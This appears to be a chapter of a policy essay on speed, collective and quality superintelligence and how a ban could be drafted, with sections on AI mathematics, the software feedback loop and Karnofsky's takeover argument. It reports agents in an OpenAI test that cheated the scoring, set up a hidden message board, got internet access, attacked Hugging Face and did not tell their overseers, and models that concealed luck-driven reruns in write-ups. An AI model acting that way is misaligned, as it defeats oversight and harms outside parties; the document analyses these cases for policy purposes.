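In all these experiments, one organisation set up the team. Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that a collective could also form without anyone planning it. Their "patchwork AGI" is a network of agents, none of them generally intelligent, that together can do everything a person can.

The argument rests largely on cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised ones. Different companies will therefore own many agents with different skills and tools. Shared communication standards already let agents find and hire one another, so an agent that lacks a skill can pass the task to one that has it. With enough agents and little friction between them, the network could cover the full range of human abilities. The agents might form something like a company with common goals, or only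 a market in which each follows its own interests and prices coordinate their work.

The transition could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It might go unnoticed, because no developer would have a finished system to test. The network could include people, such as experts whom the agents hire for narrow jobs. To manage the risk, Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and the real financial system. They also propose safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation.

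This is an argument that a patchwork could emerge, not evidence that one is emerging. It also depends on individual models having large gaps in their abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. As single models become more general, they leave fewer gaps for other agents to fill, though the argument from cost remains. A patchwork that only matched human abilities would not be a superintelligence unless it was also very large, very fast or unusually well coordinated.

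### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, with each agent in its own isolated environment and with weaker safeguards than its public products have. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, agents looking for ways to cheat on the test worked out how to leave messages for one another, got access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

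Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the test involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These details come from OpenAI's own inquiry and a separate one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

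The group showed most of the gains from coordination. Agents divided the work, offered their expertise in exchange for help, and continued what others had begun. One agent asked the rest to hold off while it prepared a step, and others waited. Another was running out of its computing budget, so it handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work made the agents far more capable than any one of them might have been, though it had no comparison with agents working alone.

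Working as a group also had drawbacks. OpenAI describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause, and agents adopted one another's mistaken beliefs. Many kept trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain, so days of effort did not raise their scores. Only a handful of agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and Axios reports that none did.

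### When a population counts as one system

A law that applies to "a system" must specify whether those agents count as 1,200 systems or one. The four obvious tests give different answers for different groups of agents.

| | Case C | Hugging Face agents | Copies serving separate customers | Market of agents with many owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common operator | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Common weights | Probably | Mostly | Yes | No |
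| Shared goal | Yes | Developed along the way | No | No |
| Communication | Yes | Yes, without permission | No | Yes |

A common operator is the easiest criterion to establish, and it identifies someone who can be held legally responsible. But OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents that never joined the group, so this test would include far too many agents. It would also miss a patchwork, because no single company runs it.

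Shared weights are a poor guide to whether agents form a collective. If one person asks a model for a recipe and another asks it for a poem, the two copies have identical weights but do not coordinate. The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, involved agents running two different models. A test based on weights would also be easy to evade, since an operator could give each agent a slightly different version of the model.

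A shared goal is closer to what people mean by "one system", but goals are hard to observe and can change. OpenAI gave each agent a separate task, so an inspector who read only the instructions would have found no shared goal. The agents developed a common purpose later, as they took up goals from one another and some stopped working on their own tasks.

Whether agents communicate is the best test for separating the 1,200 agents from the rest. The test needs a threshold, because almost any two programs on the internet can exchange messages. A reasonable threshold is that some agents' output regularly changes what others do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable groups that exchange a lot of information, and for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. The second sign matters more for a ban because it measures what coordination adds. An examiner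 could test for it by giving the same problem to the group and to each member separately, but only if someone already knew which agents belonged to the group.

That may be the hardest part. OpenAI had switched off communication between these agents, so a register of approved connections would have listed none. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier version of the message board, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, even though it ran every one of them and could read their messages.

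## Quality: thinking that numbers and speed do not replace

A quality superintelligence would solve problems that may be beyond a weaker system, however long that system works and however many copies it has. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's idea as a system that could do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, though it might not be better or faster at the work they can do. Bostrom supported the idea with analogies to animals and to people who lack a particular mental faculty.

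### Animals and missing faculties

A chimpanzee can't learn algebra, and a thousand years of study or a thousand companions wouldn't change that. Bostrom argued that brain size does not explain this, because some large animals have bigger brains than people. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. The organisation of the human brain seems to matter, and if better organisation made so much difference once, further improvements could make a large difference again.

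The elephant is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly coordinates movement. People have roughly three times as many neurons as elephants in the cerebral cortex, the part that matters most for reasoning, so quantity may explain part of the gap. People also learn most of what they know from others. Someone who grew up alone would not invent algebra, which took many people thousands of years to develop. But nobody can teach a chimpanzee enough to join that effort, so there is still some difference between individual human and chimpanzee minds.

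The other analogy is with people who lack a single faculty, such as those with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum a simple tune despite normal hearing and reasoning. A thousand of them would be no better at it than one. Bostrom inferred that ordinary human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as general processing power, and that there may be useful talents no human has. People would not notice the lack, just as someone who had never met a musical person might not suspect that tunes exist.

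However, a person with amusia can identify a tune by measuring the frequency of each note and comparing the results with a score. This is very slow, but it works. If every missing faculty has a workaround like this, a difference in quality amounts to a difference in speed.

### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch made a general argument of this sort in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It has four steps:

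1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any such program by hand.
3. People can also create explanations, and this ability is universal too. Whatever anyone can explain, a person can come to understand.
4. Two minds that both have this ability can therefore differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with computers.

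Deutsch accepts that people differ in kind from chimpanzees, which do not create explanations. But on this view, no superintelligence would differ in kind from people in the same way.

The second step proves less than it seems to, because people could in principle run a better mind by hand without gaining its understanding. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion FLOP to produce one token. A person who did one operation every ten seconds would take more than 60,000 years to produce that token, and would not understand the answer any better at the end. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, imagining someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language.

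A difference that is "only speed" can also be too large for any hardware to make up. Factoring a 250-digit product of two 125-digit primes by trying every possible divisor in turn could take about 10^125 divisions. A computer doing a billion billion divisions each second would need more than 10^90 years. In 2020 researchers factored a number of this size using a better algorithm, the number field sieve. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, but it was spread over many machines. Both methods run on the same universal machine and give the same answer, so strictly they differ only in speed. If two minds differ as much in how they search for ideas, one can be hopelessly beyond the other without violating universality.

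The third step is the least secure. Computer scientists have an exact definition of a universal computer, but nobody has an exact definition of an explanation, so Deutsch's claim remains a conjecture. The claim also concerns understanding rather than discovery, and most mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. Deutsch has a good reply to the worry that some explanations are too big for a human head. He argues that people invent concepts and notation to compress them. A physics student learns in one year what took the field centuries to work out. But somebody had to find those concepts, and universality does not limit how long that takes.

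### What each view implies for a ban

If quality reduces to speed and memory, Case Q is only a compact version of Cases S and C. Limits on the speed and number of running systems would then restrain all three, but a ban that only stopped developers from making better models would fail, because an operator could get the same results by adding chips to a lawful model.

If speed and numbers cannot substitute for quality, limits on them would not cover Case Q. But a ban on creating it would achieve more, because no number of lawful systems could replace it.

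Lawmakers can leave the philosophy unsettled and ask how many attempts by a weaker system are worth one by a stronger system, which is what matters in practice. If the number is ten, anyone with ten times the hardware can match the stronger system. Nobody can do so if the number is a trillion, and the stronger system then differs in kind for every legal purpose. The number will vary from task to task, and what counts as affordable will change as chips get cheaper.

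### Telling quality from quantity

*Superintelligence 5* notes that it isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of intelligence by some factor would mean. The exchange rate gives one answer, and an examiner can measure it by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same problems and the same total computation. A model with a tenth as many active weights can make about ten attempts with the computation the stronger model uses for one. If those ten attempts do as well as the stronger model's one, more computation can make up for the stronger model's whole advantage.

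If they do worse, the examiner can keep adding attempts. The success rate may rise steadily or stay at zero. A run of failures puts a rough upper limit on the chance of success per attempt, but it can't prove that success is impossible. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*k*. So after 1,000 failures, *p* is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a million or zero.

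More attempts can make up for a weaker model, but not always. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. It fixed 16% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best systems of the time with one attempt. On harder programming problems, the small model Gemma 2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7% with 10,000. Models from the older Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts.

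Training can make a model's good answers more frequent or make new ones possible. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training on reasoning problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the originals solved more when each model got a few hundred attempts per problem. In those cases, training had only made good answers more frequent. *ProRL* (2025) found that much longer training did produce solutions the original model never reached in any number of attempts tested. These models were small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

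First Proof, a challenge in early 2026, came closer to the frontier by using ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from mathematicians' own research. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two. Outsiders then built networks of models that checked one another's work, but these proved only one more. Google's and OpenAI's internal systems at least partly solved eight. This suggests a gap in quality, although nobody controlled for how much computation each system used. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

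### The mathematics of late 2026

The proofs that AI systems produced in the following months are better evidence, because many experts had spent decades on the problems. But solving a famous problem doesn't always take a new idea. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, it did so by combining known techniques. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar account of an October result on the Riemann zeta function, whose proof mainly makes two existing methods compatible. A system that has read the whole literature might find such combinations through memory alone, and Deutsch counts memory as quantity.

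#### Unique Games

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, is about colouring the points of a network. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying colours for one point and following the links. The conjecture is that if the best colouring satisfies only 99% of the rules, then with enough colours, finding one that satisfies even 1% is as hard as the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check.

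OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Here, a code is a redundant way of writing down a proposed answer, so that a checker can catch a false one by reading only a few symbols. Researchers already had the "long code" and the "short code", and Moshkovitz recognised neither in the model's recursive construction. These were first impressions, texted on the day of the release, and Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz also still thought that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

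However, people can also invent new codes. Three weeks earlier, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had posted a proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that their proof also used a new error-correcting code and that Minzer had spent seven years on related problems. Given more time, people might well have proved the full conjecture.

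The model may have needed remarkably little thinking. The average result in the October release took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which they think rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. At 10 tokens a second, the crude human pace used for Case S, 20 million tokens is about 14 weeks of full-time work. No one would expect a good mathematician to need only that long for a question that specialists had failed to settle in 24 years.

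If Unique Games took anything close to the average, neither speed nor numbers explains the proof. The model must have produced better ideas, drawn on more knowledge, or both. Some of that advantage probably came from enormous amounts of practice during training. If so, the quality itself came from quantity, but a limit on running the finished model would not apply to training.

The average may mislead, though, because OpenAI's announcement gives no separate figure for Unique Games. The 372 results took about 1,100 hours in total, so one difficult proof could have taken several hundred. Even the full 1,100 hours would be far less than the century of agent work that may have gone into the Navier–Stokes proof. "One agent" may also have followed several lines of thought at once, since OpenAI said that an earlier Pro model, GPT-5 Pro, did some of its computation in parallel. The model also failed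 on most of the problems it tried, of which there were about 4,000 according to Leech and colleagues. If each failure also took three hours, the model worked about 32 hours per success.

Results from August allow a rough comparison at equal cost. Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026) reports that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems for under $2,000 each. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. By September OpenAI had a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The October results, apparently from that newer model, included several far more famous problems and seem to have cost no more per success. This suggests that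 the newer model was better and did not just do more work. Confirming this would require knowing which problems Astra failed on and how often it tried them.

#### VP ≠ VNP

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are sums of the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. VP ≠ VNP means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, although one does compute the determinant.

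Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as

exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* · log *n*), so both bounds eventually overtake every polynomial. The different exponents suggest that the two companies' models found different arguments.

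There is some indirect evidence of new ideas here. One measure of the permanent's difficulty is the size of the determinant needed to express it. Before October, the best lower bound on that size grew with the square of *n*. OpenAI's October release raised this to the cube, as Aaronson noted at the time. Within two months, VP ≠ VNP implied that the size grows faster than every power of *n*. More of the same method would be unlikely to give such a jump.

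But we can't tell from the jump what produced it. A better model could have had the idea on its first try, or an ordinary one could have found it after a hundred thousand tries. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the machine-checked version, while staff helped with the presentation. Neither company seems to have publicised how much computation its proof took or how many attempts failed first.

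#### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in December by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

One example is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the proof must rule out every possible smooth match. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the main paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the computer-checked proof relies on counting solutions to "nonabelian monopole" equations from mathematical physics.

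Both tools are more than 20 years old. The spheres are new, and so is a theory of how gluing pieces of space together affects the first invariant. One reading is that the model succeeded through quantity, checking a great many candidate spaces against known tests until one worked. Another is that it succeeded through quality, because topologists had the same tests for decades and did not know which spaces to try. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) that OpenAI has disclosed neither the model nor the computation behind the result, so choosing between these readings is a guess.

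| | Unique Games | VP ≠ VNP | Smooth 4D Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | No separate figure; October average was about three hours of Pro thinking | No figure publicised | Not disclosed |
| Parallel attempts | Probably one agent; number of tries unclear | No figure publicised | Not disclosed |
| New ideas | A new recursive code | Probably new methods, since the bound far exceeds earlier ones | New spheres and gluing theory, with known kinds of invariant |

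OpenAI could learn much more from an experiment that is cheap by its standards. The August version of Astra finished training before the Unique Games proof existed. The company could cut it off from the internet, give it the conjecture 1,000 times and check the answers with the proof checker Lean. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, this would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A few successes would show roughly how many attempts by Astra match one by the newer model. A thousand failures would mean that Astra's chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, and OpenAI could then decide whether to pay for a million attempts.

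## How one form can produce the others

Bostrom distinguishes an intelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something else. For example, people failed for 24 years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, but they built a model that proved it. *Superintelligence 5* summarises the argument that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, because they suit different tasks, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others.

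"Ultimately" doesn't specify how long this would take. Anyone drafting a ban that permits one form needs an estimate, because a conversion that takes fifty years matters much less than one that takes six months. They also need to know which steps the conversion requires, since a law may be able to block some of them.

### From speed or numbers to quality

Fast or numerous systems can produce a better model by doing AI research. A researcher proposes a change to the training data, architecture or training method, writes the code, tests it by training small models, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Once enough changes have worked at small scale, the developer combines them and trains a large model. Human researchers built today's models this way, so the work doesn't require greater than human intelligence. Human-level systems could do it at the speed of Case S or with the numbers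 of Case C, and the final training run could produce Case Q.

Much of this work is less glamorous than inventing new architectures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per run and fairly easy tests, so the relative gains may differ for frontier models. But thousands of agents could easily divide the work of collecting and filtering text.

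A second route needs hardly any new research. A team of copies works on a set of problems, and the developer trains a single model to reproduce the team's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used distillation in January 2025, when it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights then solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained a model of that size by trial and error on problems instead of on examples, it solved 47%.

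Distillation alone usually produces an imitation that takes less compute to run. To train a more capable model, the developer first has to get better answers than the existing model normally gives, by letting it think longer, use tools or work with many other copies, which is called amplification. A developer can alternate amplification and distillation. A team of copies solves problems that one copy can't, training teaches a single copy to solve them, and copies of the new model then form a stronger team. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a cycle of this kind in 2018 as a way to train powerful systems under human supervision.

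AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, turned a large quantity of search into better judgment in a single neural network. Before each move in training, it simulated 1,600 lines of play, which usually led to a better move than the network would have picked without simulation. Training then adjusted the network to pick that better move directly. The program started with random play and learned from no human games. After 40 days, the network without simulation was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had used simulation to beat the European champion in 2015.

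The rules of Go determine who won, so each round of training had a reliable signal. Formal proofs and many programs provide a similar signal. Where nobody can check the answers, the cycle can train a team's mistakes into its successor. It also can't teach an idea that no member of the team has, unless the search finds it by chance.

### From quality to speed and numbers

Turning a quality superintelligence into a collective one is much easier than the reverse. Case Q is one copy running at human speed, but its developer can load the weights onto more chips. The cluster that trained it could probably run tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, so the conversion could happen within days of the end of training.

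Making Case Q faster takes a little more work. The operator can buy faster hardware or distil the model into a smaller one. A model with a tenth as many weights can run up to ten times faster on the same chip, but this is only useful if the smaller model is nearly as capable. Case Q might be very good at finding such a model, or at designing better chips, though a factory would still need months to make the chips.

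Converting between speed and numbers needs no research at all, only a different use of the same chips.

### The software feedback loop

How fast the conversions happen depends partly on whether AI research speeds itself up. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's basic formula:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does the research, a better system adds to the effort. Improvement speeds up if effort rises faster than recalcitrance.

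Economists make this precise with a quantity called software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. If AI does all the research, then doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort without a single new chip. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes

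2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain if the first doubling takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 13 months |
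| 2 | 0.71 | 7 months |

Crowding among researchers, which λ measures, would bring the numbers in the middle column closer to 1. The value of *r* also cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to how much work a chip can do.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated these quantities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that full automation of AI research would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. That range is wide partly because "full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with a slightly better AI or with a million far better ones. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that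 more than ten years' worth would.

A median of 1.2 is only just above the threshold, and the range extends far to either side of it. The estimate makes acceleration plausible, but it is not a measurement. It also concerns efficiency, not quality. A developer who doubles software efficiency can run twice as many copies or use the gain to train a better model, so the loop contributes to all three forms.

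### Whether experiments would hold the loop back

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A laboratory that replaces 1,000 researchers with 100,000 agents has fewer chips left for experiments, because the agents also need chips to run. In the earlier example of a training cluster, 100,000 agents used a fifth of the hardware.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this:

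software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With 100 times the labour and four-fifths of the computing power, the laboratory would progress only about 11 times as fast. The feedback loop is also harder to sustain when only labour grows. If *r* was estimated from years in which labour and computing power grew together, it must be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate.

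Even this may overstate what the loop can do, because in the formula enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If the next advance can only be tested in a training run that takes 100 days, even a million researchers will have to wait 100 days for the result.

The best reply is that software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each gain in efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, labour and experiments would still grow together, and the threshold would go back to 1. This argument works for tests on small models, but less well for ideas that help only at large scale, because every test of them has to be large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such ideas weaken the loop. But he thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how companies measure their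 progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

The little data available from inside a company is hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company will also buy more chips for its researchers as they become more productive, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to below half.

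### Evidence from 2026

Choosing better experiments is one way to get around a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The AI designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions for comparison.

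Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computation, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for the 2.3 estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. In Tadepalli's formula, making each experiment count for 2.3 would speed up software progress by about half.

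The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout the period with no clear acceleration. So the recent gain was mostly in how soon the models reach a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the AI systems' submissions. The model found none with a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions had one either. The tasks seem to reward combining known methods well. They also provide a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

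*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that required invention. Two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

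Newer models that probably had the published method in their training data did better, but still failed to match it. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers similar evidence from two case studies, in which agents did the engineering for unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected the results.

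These findings are in some tension with *TasteVal*. The most likely explanation is that AI is already very good at improving a number it can measure quickly, but much less reliable at deciding what is worth trying or whether a result is real. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness in judging proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. However, each of these tests covers a few tasks or one kind of judgment, and the Epoch AI test compares the models with a single human paper. Stronger models have come out since.

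The other major evidence comes from training runs. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

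If research done by AI caused the change, the feedback loop may have begun. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. Human work could have produced a sudden improvement when OpenAI used all of it at once. The ratio of seven is also high largely because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and mentions a worry that the break is an artefact of measurement. Broader indices of ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

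The 2026 evidence supports the claim that AI makes some parts of AI research much more efficient, but the loss data can't show that AI is improving itself. Nobody has publicly shown a group of AI systems producing a better frontier model without people directing the work. But human-level systems directed by people would be enough for one form of superintelligence to produce another, and a ban has to account for that too.

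### What follows for a ban

If the conversions work, a law that permits one form will only delay the others. Suppose a law prohibits Case Q but lets the operator of Case C do AI research. The operator could then break the law with one training run, and each advance in research would make that run smaller and easier to hide. Multiplied together, the gains that Patel and Han measured are about 44-fold. Another gain of that size would cut a training run of 10^25 FLOP to about 2 × 10^23, well below the cap of 10^24 in the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

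If the law also bars training and AI research, human-level systems have no lawful way to produce Case Q, however fast or numerous they are. Some of the other conversions remain lawful.

| Conversion | What it requires | Does a bar on training and AI research stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or collective to quality | Research and a training run, or training on a team's answers | Yes |
| Quality to collective | Copying the weights | No |
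| Quality to speed | Faster hardware, or a smaller model | Only the smaller model |
| Between speed and collective | Using the same chips differently | No |

The bar therefore has to arrive before Case Q does. After that, one lawful copy would be enough to supply the rest.

A ban also has to cover every kind of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out more generally that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning and give them time to find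 better ways to train.

Barring research is harder, because much of it looks like ordinary programming or mathematics. A ban on automated AI research, like the one a British bill proposes, has to distinguish it from that ordinary work. If the objection about experiments is right, and new ideas are of little use until somebody tests them by training models, then a ban on training that includes small runs would also hold back most research. Tadepalli likewise sees the importance of computing power as a reason to restrict what companies use for research. Such restrictions would achieve much less if clever agents can make progress with very few experiments.

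Either way, the bar blocks this route only while it holds, and the stock of possible training text keeps growing in the meantime. At 10 tokens a second each, the 100,000 agents of Case C would write about 30 trillion tokens a year, twice as much text as the 15-trillion-token training run in the earlier example. Most of it would be routine, but some would consist of solved problems and checked proofs, which are ideal for distillation. If the bar lapsed after ten years, or if somebody stole the archive, the first new model could be much better than the last lawful one.

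### What can improve while the weights stay fixed

The simplest way to change a model's performance without changing its weights is to let it think longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely and predicted results more often. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, and it cost 53% more. But the benefit is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from a 14% loss to more than a doubling.

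Operators can also give agents better tools, instructions and ways to divide work, or buy more and faster chips, none of which requires training.

Stored knowledge may matter more in the long run. A copy that solves a problem on its thousandth attempt can write down the solution, and every other copy can then use it on its first. Human brains have probably changed little in the past 5,000 years, but people can now do things nobody could do then, because they inherited writing, mathematics and machines. A population of agents with fixed weights could build up its own methods in the same way. But each copy has to find and read what it needs, and a model can use only so much text at once.

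Agents could also write conventional software that does what they can't. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though none of its programmers could have. It relied on fast search and chess knowledge that people had largely coded by hand. Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody knows how to write a general intelligence this way. If agents learned how, a law that defined AI by its trained weights would not cover the result.

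## Whether large numbers of human-level systems are dangerous enough to ban

Cases S and C contain only human-level systems, which could do most of the work that businesses want from AI, so banning them would give up far more economic benefit than banning Case Q alone. Human-level systems might build a better one, which is a reason to ban them, but a law could try to block that step directly. A ban on the human-level systems themselves needs the further argument that enough of them could cause a catastrophe even if none thinks better than a person.

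### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made that argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. It has five main premises:

1. Developers build an AI that can do any intellectual task a person could do while working remotely.
2. With the computing power that training took, the developer can run several hundred million copies for a year.
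3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to fit more copies onto it, until there are billions of them.
4. The copies coordinate to overpower people.
5. People can't shut them down in time.

If all five hold, humanity faces an opponent with ordinary human skills but a population and resources similar to humanity's. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about this as much as we would about a vast number of skilled people on another planet attacking us over the internet.

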